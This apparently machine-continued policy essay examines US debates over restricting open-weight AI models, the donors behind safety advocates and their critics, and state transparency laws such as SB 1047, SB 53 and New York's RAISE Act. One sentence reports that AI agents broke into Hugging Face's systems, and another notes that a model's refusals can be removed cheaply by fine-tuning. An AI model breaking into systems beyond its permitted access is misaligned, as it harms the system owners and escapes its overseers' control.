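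Some people thought any limit would come too late. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

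Without stopping downloads, a government could still forbid companies to host or use models it has not approved. This would greatly limit the use of a model the size of K3, which few users can run on their own machines. Start-ups and cloud companies would obey, but a hostile government with its own data centre or a criminal renting computers abroad would not. The rule could therefore be fairly effective at reducing American dependence on Chinese models, but much less effective against deliberate misuse. It would also become less effective as smaller models became more capable. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

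### When the objections would defeat a narrow rule

Both objections are strong against a rule that covers every large model. A narrow rule would forbid publishing weights only when tests show that a model could help cause a catastrophe, and would lift the restriction once defences could counter the threat. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes letting developers open a model in proportion to the evidence that it is safe.

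The argument about power defeats this rule only if waiting a few months for a small number of models would badly harm the public. It would if Howard's feedback loop were strong, because a short delay would then grow into a permanent lead. That has not happened so far, and open developers have stayed within months of the frontier for more than two years. But they were free to publish throughout, some may have caught up by copying closed models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately well before they release anything. If the laboratories do gain a lasting lead, letting others publish will not close the gap by itself, because no company has to publish its best model.

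LeCun could object that people use the best system available, so even a short delay sends them to closed companies. The strength of that objection depends on whether a developer can remove the dangerous ability and publish the rest. Moonshot's experience suggests that this is sometimes possible. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, yet the testing company Artificial Analysis still scored the model at 55, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. A rule aimed at hacking would therefore have left the public with a very good general model. In biology, removing the dangerous ability could make a model much less useful, because a model without the knowledge needed for weapons may also be worse at medicine.

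The argument about China defeats the rule only if foreign developers would publish models with the same dangerous ability, not just similar general scores, at about the same time. If an American company were ready to publish a model that hacks as well as the best closed ones, and Chinese open models were six months behind, a restriction would give defenders up to six months to prepare. AISI values the gap for this reason. The delay would help little if defenders didn't use it or if a Chinese model arrived two weeks later.

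The rule would also have to put American developers at a real disadvantage. Suppose it had covered any model less than 90 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's index. Of the five models in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3.1 Pro were that close. Meta could have published Llama after another 19 days, and Kimi was beyond the rule's reach. Ergo was too far behind to be affected. In December 2026 such a rule would have driven hardly anyone to Chinese models, but it would not have made anyone much safer either.

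That could change if an American open developer caught up, or if Chinese developers began to hold back. Moonshot has already held back on hacking, and *Beyond the Binary* raised the possibility that Beijing would restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. An American release could then be the only public source of a dangerous ability, and the objection about foreign models would no longer apply to it.

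## Who pays the advocates and who pays their critics

Opponents of restrictions on open models also asked who was paying the people who proposed them. In Reason, Neil Chilson presented CAIP's bill as the work of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find the best ways of doing good. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and a few very rich donors who take that danger seriously fund much of the work on it. Critics suspected that these donors' money had put permits on Washington's agenda.

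Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest of the donors. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money. In a call for proposals on AI governance, it said that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in the grants it recommended, but that each gave far less to the cause. A researcher or campaigner it turns down therefore has few comparable funders to approach.

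### Open Philanthropy's grants

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had, in Politico's words, "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Another fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI.

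This is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the federal agencies. Other organisations, such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, run similar programmes. Congressional offices welcome them because Congress has few technical experts of its own.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But in a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Both statements can be true, since a programme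 can attract mostly people who agree with its founder without testing their beliefs.

Politico did not show that any fellow had written a rule about open models. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and said the senator made his own decisions. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where such fellows come from. That is reasonable even if every fellow gives honest advice, because staff who read a memo on licensing should know who paid its author.

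The fellowships were a small part of the total. The largest grants went to think tanks:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its 2019 launch | Founding the centre |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Salaries |
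| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | A grant to the group |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $828,049 | April 2024 | Salaries and running costs |

The last row comes from the grant record published by Open Philanthropy (2024), and the others come from Politico. None of the stated purposes mentions open weights or a publication ban, but some of the recipients supported restrictions. The Center for AI Safety later suggested thresholds that covered Llama 2, and Paul Scharre, whose work at the Center for a New American Security had received a separate grant in 2020, later advocated licensing.

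RAND is the closest link between the grants and a licensing system. On April 19, 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made that request because the text was not yet final. It also said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

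Open Philanthropy's first grant to RAND that year came in the same month. Alstott had shown his proposal to 40 offices by April 19, so he had presumably started on it before the money arrived. Although the timing looks suspicious, it fits Open Philanthropy choosing an organisation whose staff already favoured licensing at least as well as it fits paying them to favour it. Alstott's request for secrecy is a better ground for complaint than the grant, because open developers could not object to a plan they had never seen.

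Politico also described ties to the companies that licensing might protect. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy officer, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who controlled how RAND spent both grants, had recently become a trustee of a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company.

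Moskovitz said that any profit from Anthropic would go to his charitable work. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Levine argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the opposite, because only a few companies could cope with licensing. Her forecast doesn't depend on the donors' motives. Even if the donors wanted licensing to enrich Anthropic, the company gave them little help. Its co-founder Jack Clark had written in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

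Some later accounts described every government job with a link to the foundation as if the foundation had paid for it. The Washington Examiner described how Matheny, then at the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET in the early Biden years. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the public paid for his White House work, unlike a Horizon fellow's. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that advisers hired under the 1970 law were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. Buchanan answered that he had followed every ethics rule and reported only to the President and senior staff. He is best known for a policy that restricted chip exports, not the publication of weights.

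### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, estimated in Techdirt in 2023 that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on the field of existential risk from AI since 2014. She used the donors' own websites and public grant databases, so other people can check her figures.

Weiss-Blatt's total later doubled, mainly because she changed what she was counting. In a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explains that her two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it gives roughly $1.2 billion or $1.5 billion, which she summarizes as "over $1 billion".

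The addition is correct, but it combines different kinds of money. Her earlier totals added up donors' grants to the field, while the $665 million is the value of a single cryptocurrency gift that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, made to the institute in 2021. Much of a gift like that can stay in reserve for years. The institute also makes grants, so counting both the gift and the grants it later funds would count some dollars twice.

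David Sacks, the White House adviser who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, used her research in November 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). The billion dollars isn't enough evidence for that claim, because it covers efforts to study the danger as well as to reduce it, and few voters read technical papers on AI safety. To show that the money created public distrust, Sacks would need to know how much of it paid for persuasion and whether that persuasion changed people's minds.

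The sum is also easy to confuse with a newer one. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. AI is a minority of the organisation's work, and global health and development has received far more of its funding.

Weiss-Blatt's research is more useful for particular grants than for totals. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. Viewers of a documentary that shows the center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, as a moderate voice between two camps would want to know about that grant. The donor paid openly for a coordinated message, so viewers don't have to guess its intentions.

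Weiss-Blatt also wrote about Stop AI, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area who fit the theory badly. The group once proposed life imprisonment for exceeding a limit of 10^25 FLOP, which is harsher than anything in Gladstone's plan or CAIP's bill. It had a few full-time members and said it was poor, and Weiss-Blatt found no billionaire behind it.

### Gladstone's contract and Beall's super PAC

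Gladstone's plan had a different funder, the State Department, which paid $250,000 for it. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the company had taken no outside funding and had no affiliation with organisations that had a stake in the result. No grant record contradicts him. Critics who tried to connect the plan to effective altruism relied on similarities in outlook. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* found a "striking resemblance" between the plan and the movement's proposals. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had written on the forum LessWrong that the paperclip maximiser was a deep and interesting question. In this thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into them.

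Though not a financial tie, Edouard Harris's interest in a thought experiment suggests that he took the risk of losing control of AI seriously before the government hired him. A State Department official choosing a contractor might have wanted to know that. But people who have thought about a danger for years are also the most likely to be able to write a plan to counter it.

VentureBeat reported that Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone and was starting what he believed was the first super PAC for AI safety. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Americans for AI Safety, as Beall's was called, launched on March 11, 2024, the day Gladstone's plan became public. He said it had secured its first investments and hoped to raise millions of dollars within months. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser,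 was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement.

Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had no part in running the super PAC or choosing its launch date. However, Beall himself connected the super PAC to the report. He praised the report and said that "now, the real work begins", meaning getting Congress to pass a law. An author who plans to raise money for a cause benefits when his report makes the cause look urgent, which is a reason for Beall to have disclosed his plans along with the report. The fundraising came after thirteen months of work on the report, so it is weak evidence that any donor influenced it.

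Gladstone also had an ordinary business interest, which its critics mostly overlooked. According to GZERO, the firm existed to write such reports and to brief officials on AI safety. A consultancy like this gets more work if officials are worried. The same is true of most defence contractors and security consultants, and governments usually deal with it by asking outsiders to check the advice. The State Department did this for some of the plan's recommendations by holding workshops with weapons experts.

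### CAIP's donors

Chilson was right about the movement behind CAIP. CAIP's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in May 2025 that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, supported CAIP more than once. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can point to a financial link between CAIP's bill and a closed-model company.

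The link to Open Philanthropy is much weaker. Green-Lowe's post, an appeal for donations, listed the funders that CAIP had approached without success in 2025, starting with Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund. He neither mentioned nor ruled out an earlier Open Philanthropy grant to CAIP. In April 2024, the month CAIP announced its bill, Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy $828,049, about half of what CAIP would need for a year. Green-Lowe counted the institute among the groups that specialised in more moderate bills, such as those providing more money for voluntary standards and a public bank of computing power.

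CAIP's funding was small and precarious. When it launched in June 2023, it had four volunteers with no political experience. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour call, and Green-Lowe hired people as quickly as he could find them. By January 2025 CAIP had ten employees, and then its income fell by more than half. It needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough for five weeks. The money did not arrive, and CAIP closed.

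Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders had offered a specific criticism. Some had told him that other projects looked more promising, others that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer, and others that third parties had told them CAIP was not a good investment. People who knew the group thought it had hired too quickly and put some employees in jobs that didn't suit them.

Press scrutiny may also have contributed to CAIP's closure. A government-relations specialist who knew Green-Lowe commented under his post that articles such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but didn't know whether this had affected CAIP's funders. If it did, the critics' investigation of the money helped close the group that had written the bill, whether or not they had found anything improper.

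Another commenter suspected that large donors avoided CAIP because they, or people close to them, owned shares in AI companies and would lose money if a law slowed those companies down. The commenter wasn't confident of this, and noted that Tallinn had funded CAIP despite his stake in Anthropic. This theory is nearly the reverse of the critics', who thought donors with AI shares would fund advocacy for permits to protect their companies from competition. Unless someone can predict which of the two a donor will do, owning shares doesn't explain much. CAIP's fate fits the commenter's theory somewhat better than the critics', but it fits ordinary doubts about a struggling organisation just as well.

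The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) stated its aims early, which is a further reason to doubt that donors bought its position. When it was introducing itself and looking for staff, it already wanted a federal authority with power to license advanced AI and to shut down its development in an emergency. The founders had chosen this policy as volunteers, and the donations of 2024 paid for more people to argue for it.

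### The money behind the opponents

The companies that opposed restrictions had far more money than CAIP. Green-Lowe put Meta's spending on lobbying in 2024 at $24 million, fifteen times CAIP's minimum annual budget. But the two figures measure different things. Meta's total covers everything it lobbied on, including privacy, children's safety and competition law, and nobody outside the company knows how much concerned open weights. CAIP's budget covers rent, research, events and a newsletter as well as its two lobbyists, who had to deal with all 535 members of Congress. Meta could no doubt have outspent CAIP many times over on open weights, but the figures don't show that it did.

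Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, compared Politico's findings with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The comparison is a useful reminder that companies buy influence too, but the $69 million covers lobbying on every subject. It also isn't comparable to the $97 million that CSET received over several years, which CSET spent mainly on research and staff at a university. In Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a critic of Open Philanthropy called the funding for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". That may well have been true of fellowships, since companies that could afford lobbyists had little need to pay for fellows.

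A fairer comparison looks at federal lobbying on both sides. Meta spent $24 million in 2024, an average of $6 million a quarter. That is nearly twice the record $3.17 million that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the second quarter of 2026.

Beall hoped to raise millions for his super PAC in 2024. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who want light, national rules for AI. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state bill on frontier models. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

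These sums are much larger than anything CAIP ever had, but little of the money can be tied to the dispute over open weights. Brockman's company mainly sells access to closed models, while Andreessen Horowitz has invested in companies that publish their weights. Both could oppose strict state laws without agreeing on whether anyone should publish a dangerous model. Election results are also a poor measure of what such money buys, because super PACs often support candidates who would have won anyway.

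Opponents of permits have also funded groups that speak on behalf of other people. Andreessen Horowitz helped start the American Innovators Network, which says it speaks for small companies. That may be right, since many small companies benefit from cheap open models, but legislators who hear from the network should still know about the firm's role, just as they should know who pays a Horizon fellow.

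Individual critics also had financial stakes. William Falcon, who ran the open-source AI platform Lightning AI, wrote on X that the idea that open models could cause extinction was very silly, and that closed models were more likely to cause it. His business would have suffered under a publication ban. That is no reason to think he was wrong, but it is a reason to look for support beyond his word, and he gave none in the post.

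### From a donor to a conclusion

1a3orn made the most serious accusation about money, that Open Philanthropy had in effect bought a conclusion. 1a3orn inferred this from the review of the biological studies, which had found that the foundation paid for much of the work that policy papers cited against open models. The studies lacked comparison groups, which is a serious flaw, but researchers without a sponsor also run experiments without proper controls, so the funding may not be the cause.

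A donor and a researcher may agree for several reasons. The donor may have paid the researcher to reach the conclusion or made it clear that future grants depended on it. The donor may have looked for researchers who already held the view. Or the same arguments may have convinced both of them separately. The Washington Examiner, which criticized the foundation's influence, acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

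In this field, it is easier to document that donors funded people who already worried about AI than that they paid people to adopt that view. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field's main ideas to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Both started work years before 2014, when Weiss-Blatt's count of the grants begins. The early researchers had little money and a small circle of private donors. Richer donors later paid for the growth of a community that already believed AI might cause human extinction.

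The grantees say they are free to disagree. CSET told Politico that it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and RAND pointed to its guidelines. Open Philanthropy says it has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it about basic premises, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks. These statements deserve little weight by themselves, because an organisation that had sold its conclusions would say the same.

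The grantees' publications are better evidence. RAND received $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023. Within a year it had published its experiment on biological attacks, which found no significant benefit from language models and so helped opponents of a ban. CSET, which received the largest grants, later published Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles's survey of research that depends on open weights. Neither publication is what Open Philanthropy would have wanted from its two most prominent think tanks if it had been paying for arguments against open models.

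Coefficient Giving's connections to AI companies have not prevented its grantees from investigating them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, had given OpenAI $30 million nine years earlier.

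These examples count against the theory that funders dictate results, but a foundation that funds only honest researchers can still give the public a one-sided picture through its choice of topics. If it funds ten studies of how criminals might misuse open models and none of what hospitals and universities would lose without them, every study may be sound, and a legislator who reads all ten will still overestimate the case for a ban. Green-Lowe's complaint that the movement spent too much on research and too little on advocacy suggests that donors influenced what people studied more than what Congress heard.

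Selection also makes agreement among experts weaker evidence that they are right. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture", whose members share forums, philosophical assumptions and donors. If ten researchers learned about AI risk from the same writings, their opinions are not independent. Campos and Schiff add that the field gets little useful feedback, because some of the dangers its researchers worry about can be observed only in the future. Biased medical researchers will eventually see patients fail to recover, but researchers who are wrong about a catastrophe twenty years away may not find out for a long time.

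An example with invented figures shows how bias should affect a reader's response to a funded warning. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that open models add serious danger. A careful research group would report danger 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 75%. If the funder's choice of researchers doubles the rate of false alarms to 60%, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 60%. If the group would report danger 90% of the time whether or not the danger were real, its warning should leave the estimate at 50%. In general, this kind of bias can make a warning worthless, but it does not make it evidence that the models are safe.

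The same reasoning applies to reassurance from people who profit from open models. Meta's scientists and Andreessen Horowitz's partners would have called open weights safe in 2023 whether or not they were, so their assurances should have changed few minds. Kapoor and colleagues deserved more attention, even though several of them worked for opponents of restrictions, because they did not find open models harmless and they set out their method, which readers could check without knowing who paid for it. Before the better experiments appeared, legislators often had little to go on except the reputation of whoever was warning or reassuring them, so donors looked more important than they would have in a field with good data.

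The donors' interests are becoming harder to separate from those of the AI companies. Stan reported in September 2026 that a further $40 billion a year for philanthropy could depend on the stock-market listings of two of these companies. If that money arrives, much more of the funding for AI safety will come from people whose wealth depends on the value of closed models, and who would gain from a ban on publishing comparable weights. A foundation could reduce the conflict by selling its shares early, as university endowments often do with large gifts of stock, and by paying sceptics to repeat its grantees' experiments.

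## The move from permits to transparency requirements

When CAIP closed in 2025, no American legislature had adopted a permit system like the one in its bill. California and New York were instead about to adopt transparency requirements. Such laws require developers to publish safety plans, test results or incidents, but developers do not need approval to release a model. Several of the people behind these laws had supported stricter rules a year earlier.

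Under a transparency requirement, a developer can lawfully publish a model's weights without anyone's approval, even if it must publish an embarrassing report the same day. A permit regime requires approval first, even if the agency grants nearly every application. CAIP's 2024 bill required such a permit for high-concern models.

The test misses laws that leave the decision to the developer but punish it for deciding wrongly. No official has to approve the release, but a cautious company may still keep the weights private for fear of a lawsuit. California's SB 1047 took this approach.

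### SB 1047 as introduced

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a month before Gladstone's plan became public. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), it was the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models, and its supporters thought California should act if Congress would not. The sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth-led group Encode.

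The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and others likely to perform as well. Before training such a model, the developer had to consider whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. It had to leave a margin for error and allow for changes others might later make to the model. A developer that could rule them out was exempt from most of the bill and could publish the weights. Otherwise, the developer had to be able to shut down the model, including all copies and modified versions, which is impossible once other people have downloaded the weights.

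The developer certified its judgment to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and risked a perjury charge if it lied. No official had to approve that judgment, so the bill required no permit for any model, but it in effect banned publishing models whose dangers the developer could not rule out. The ban might have covered many models. MIRI told NTIA the same spring that nobody could yet determine a model's full abilities, and an honest developer who agreed could not have certified a highly capable model.

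### The opponents' demands and the amendments

Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li also opposed it, writing in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would harm open-source development. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies supported it.

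Phillips-Robins and Singer list the main complaints. Developers would face new liability if their models caused or materially enabled critical harms. The shutdown duty would threaten open-source development. Cloud companies would have to monitor what their customers were training, which raised worries about surveillance and about rivals learning about each other's business. Critics also thought a fixed compute threshold would become obsolete as training became more efficient, so the law would cover routine models and miss smaller dangerous ones.

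Wiener amended the bill several times before the legislature passed it at the end of August.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop all copies and modified versions | Only copies that the developer controls |
| Modified copies | The original developer could be responsible however much someone else changed the model | Anyone who spends more than $10 million and a large amount of compute on fine-tuning becomes responsible for the result |
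| New agency | A Frontier Model Division receives certifications and issues guidance | No division, but a nine-member board updates the thresholds and sets rules for audits |
| Penalties | Perjury charges for false certifications, and civil penalties before any harm | No perjury charges, and civil penalties only for actual harm or an imminent threat |

Open developers most needed the change to the shutdown duty because it removed the only condition that no open-weight release could have met.

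The change on modified copies protected start-ups that adapt other people's models, because a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning took on none of the developer's duties. It helped the original developer less, because removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. The original developer therefore remained responsible for the modification that safety advocates worried about most, and had to take reasonable care to prevent such copies from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

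The changes to the agency and the penalties owed more to Anthropic, which had requested them in a July letter. Wiener acknowledged that many of the August amendments came from the company. Open-source developers had also objected to the agency and the perjury provision, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced the changes, but the amendments were not simply a concession to the developers.

Under the final bill, developers could still publish weights without approval, but they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The penalty for a first violation that led to harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones could reach 30%, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. Meta could have afforded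 those penalties, but the accompanying lawsuits and publicity might have given it a stronger reason to keep its weights private.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought the bill should have accounted for whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes important decisions or uses sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules informed by an empirical study of what AI systems could do.

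Newsom did not mention open weights. Many open developers would have worried if he had acted on his first objection, because a law that covered small, dangerous models would have affected far more of them than SB 1047 would have.

His stated reasons also fit poorly with SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same compute threshold as in the bill he vetoed. If he had mainly objected to regulating by size, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The two bills differed much more in what they required of developers, so the burden on the industry, which opponents had campaigned hard on, probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggests.

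### CAIP's second bill

CAIP responded to the events of 2024 by narrowing its permit system. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced the Responsible AI Act on April 29, 2025. The bill exempted makers of AI with narrow uses and developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Before deploying a frontier system, other developers would need to hire independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate to prevent a catastrophe, and then get a permit. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit.

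The $1 billion exemption covered nearly every open developer. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second might rent for $2.50 an hour. At that price:

$1 billion ÷ $2.50 an hour = 400 million chip-hours

400 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second ≈ 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 15 times the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and nearly 600 times the level at which CAIP's first bill began monitoring. A company that trains many models could reach $1 billion in total even if none of them were that large, so Meta might still have needed permits.

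The answer to the test was still no for developers above the exemption. Private auditors might have had less reason than a government office to reject every open release, but they would have faced the same difficulty, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy's summary, also lists emergency powers and hardware monitoring among the main provisions. The group had accepted that its thresholds were too low, but not that the government should lack the power to refuse a release.

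### What SB 53 requires of an open-weight developer

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and other experts for recommendations, and they reported in June 2025. On July 9, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 from a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing into a transparency bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes the new provisions to the experts' recommendations and their approach of "trust, but verify". Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect in January 2026.

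SB 53 defines deployment to include letting other people use, modify or copy a model, so publishing the weights counts. The main duties of an open-weight developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million are to:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights
- review the framework every year and publish any important change within 30 days
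- publish a report when it releases a model, or earlier, with the model's intended uses, the results of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

Smaller companies with a model above the compute threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but they don't have to publish the framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

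A developer that publishes its weights can do everything on this list. The law does not require it to monitor users, stop people from fine-tuning the model or recall copies. Nor must it claim that its safeguards would survive a determined user, as long as it does not mislead the public about them. The law also adopts part of the marginal-risk argument by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

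The compute threshold may not cover some of the best open models. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights at a time, and as a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each word fragment. Moonshot would therefore have needed about 160 trillion word fragments to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Unless Moonshot used an unusually large amount of text or a lot of computing power for later training, Kimi K3, which caused so much alarm in July 2026, was probably below the threshold.

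Companies above the threshold can also comply without disclosing much. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the think tank LawAI who favours stronger federal rules, gives the example of xAI. The company's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could endanger humanity, but its published framework describes precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company write a better one. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

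### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It required similar disclosures but also barred large developers from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an unreasonable risk of an incident that killed more than 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. As with the final SB 1047, developers did not need approval to publish a model, but they could break the law by publishing one they had wrongly judged safe.

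The AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM had founded, told legislators that RAISE was unworkable and later paid for advertisements against it. The coalition opposed the bill even though it left out the shutdown duty, the provision of SB 1047 that had most threatened open releases. Because RAISE also barred risky deployments, this opposition does not by itself show that open developers reject all transparency rules.

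Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's law. The agreement removed the ban on risky deployments, so an open developer could publish weights without getting approval or violating a separate safety standard. New York kept a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave its financial regulator some power to write detailed rules.

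Illinois later passed a third law, which adds outside audits but does not require approval before release. Bullock doubts that these audits will be strict, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and strict auditors may lose customers to lenient ones. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common subjects.

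### Whether the backlash caused the change

Phillips-Robins and Singer write that the new bills' focus on transparency was partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047. They worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose president co-led Newsom's expert group, so they were well placed to know but not entirely detached.

After opponents attacked SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it and appointed a group of experts, whose recommendations Wiener used in SB 53. Li was a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and helped lead the expert group, so criticism of the bill could directly influence the next law. Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, which gave him good reason to write a milder bill even if he still thought SB 1047 was right.

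Some advocates and critics looked for common ground before the experts began their work. In October 2024, a few weeks after the veto, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball published a joint proposal in TIME. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had supported SB 1047, while Ball, then a policy researcher outside the industry, had criticised it. They proposed that leading companies disclose major new abilities when they first observe them, publish the goals they train their models to follow and their arguments for why the models are safe, and protect whistleblowers. These measures could appeal both to people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and want warning of it, and to people who doubt this and want evidence. Ball also drafted a statute whose definitions list an open-weights release as one of several ways to distribute a model, alongside access through a developer's service.

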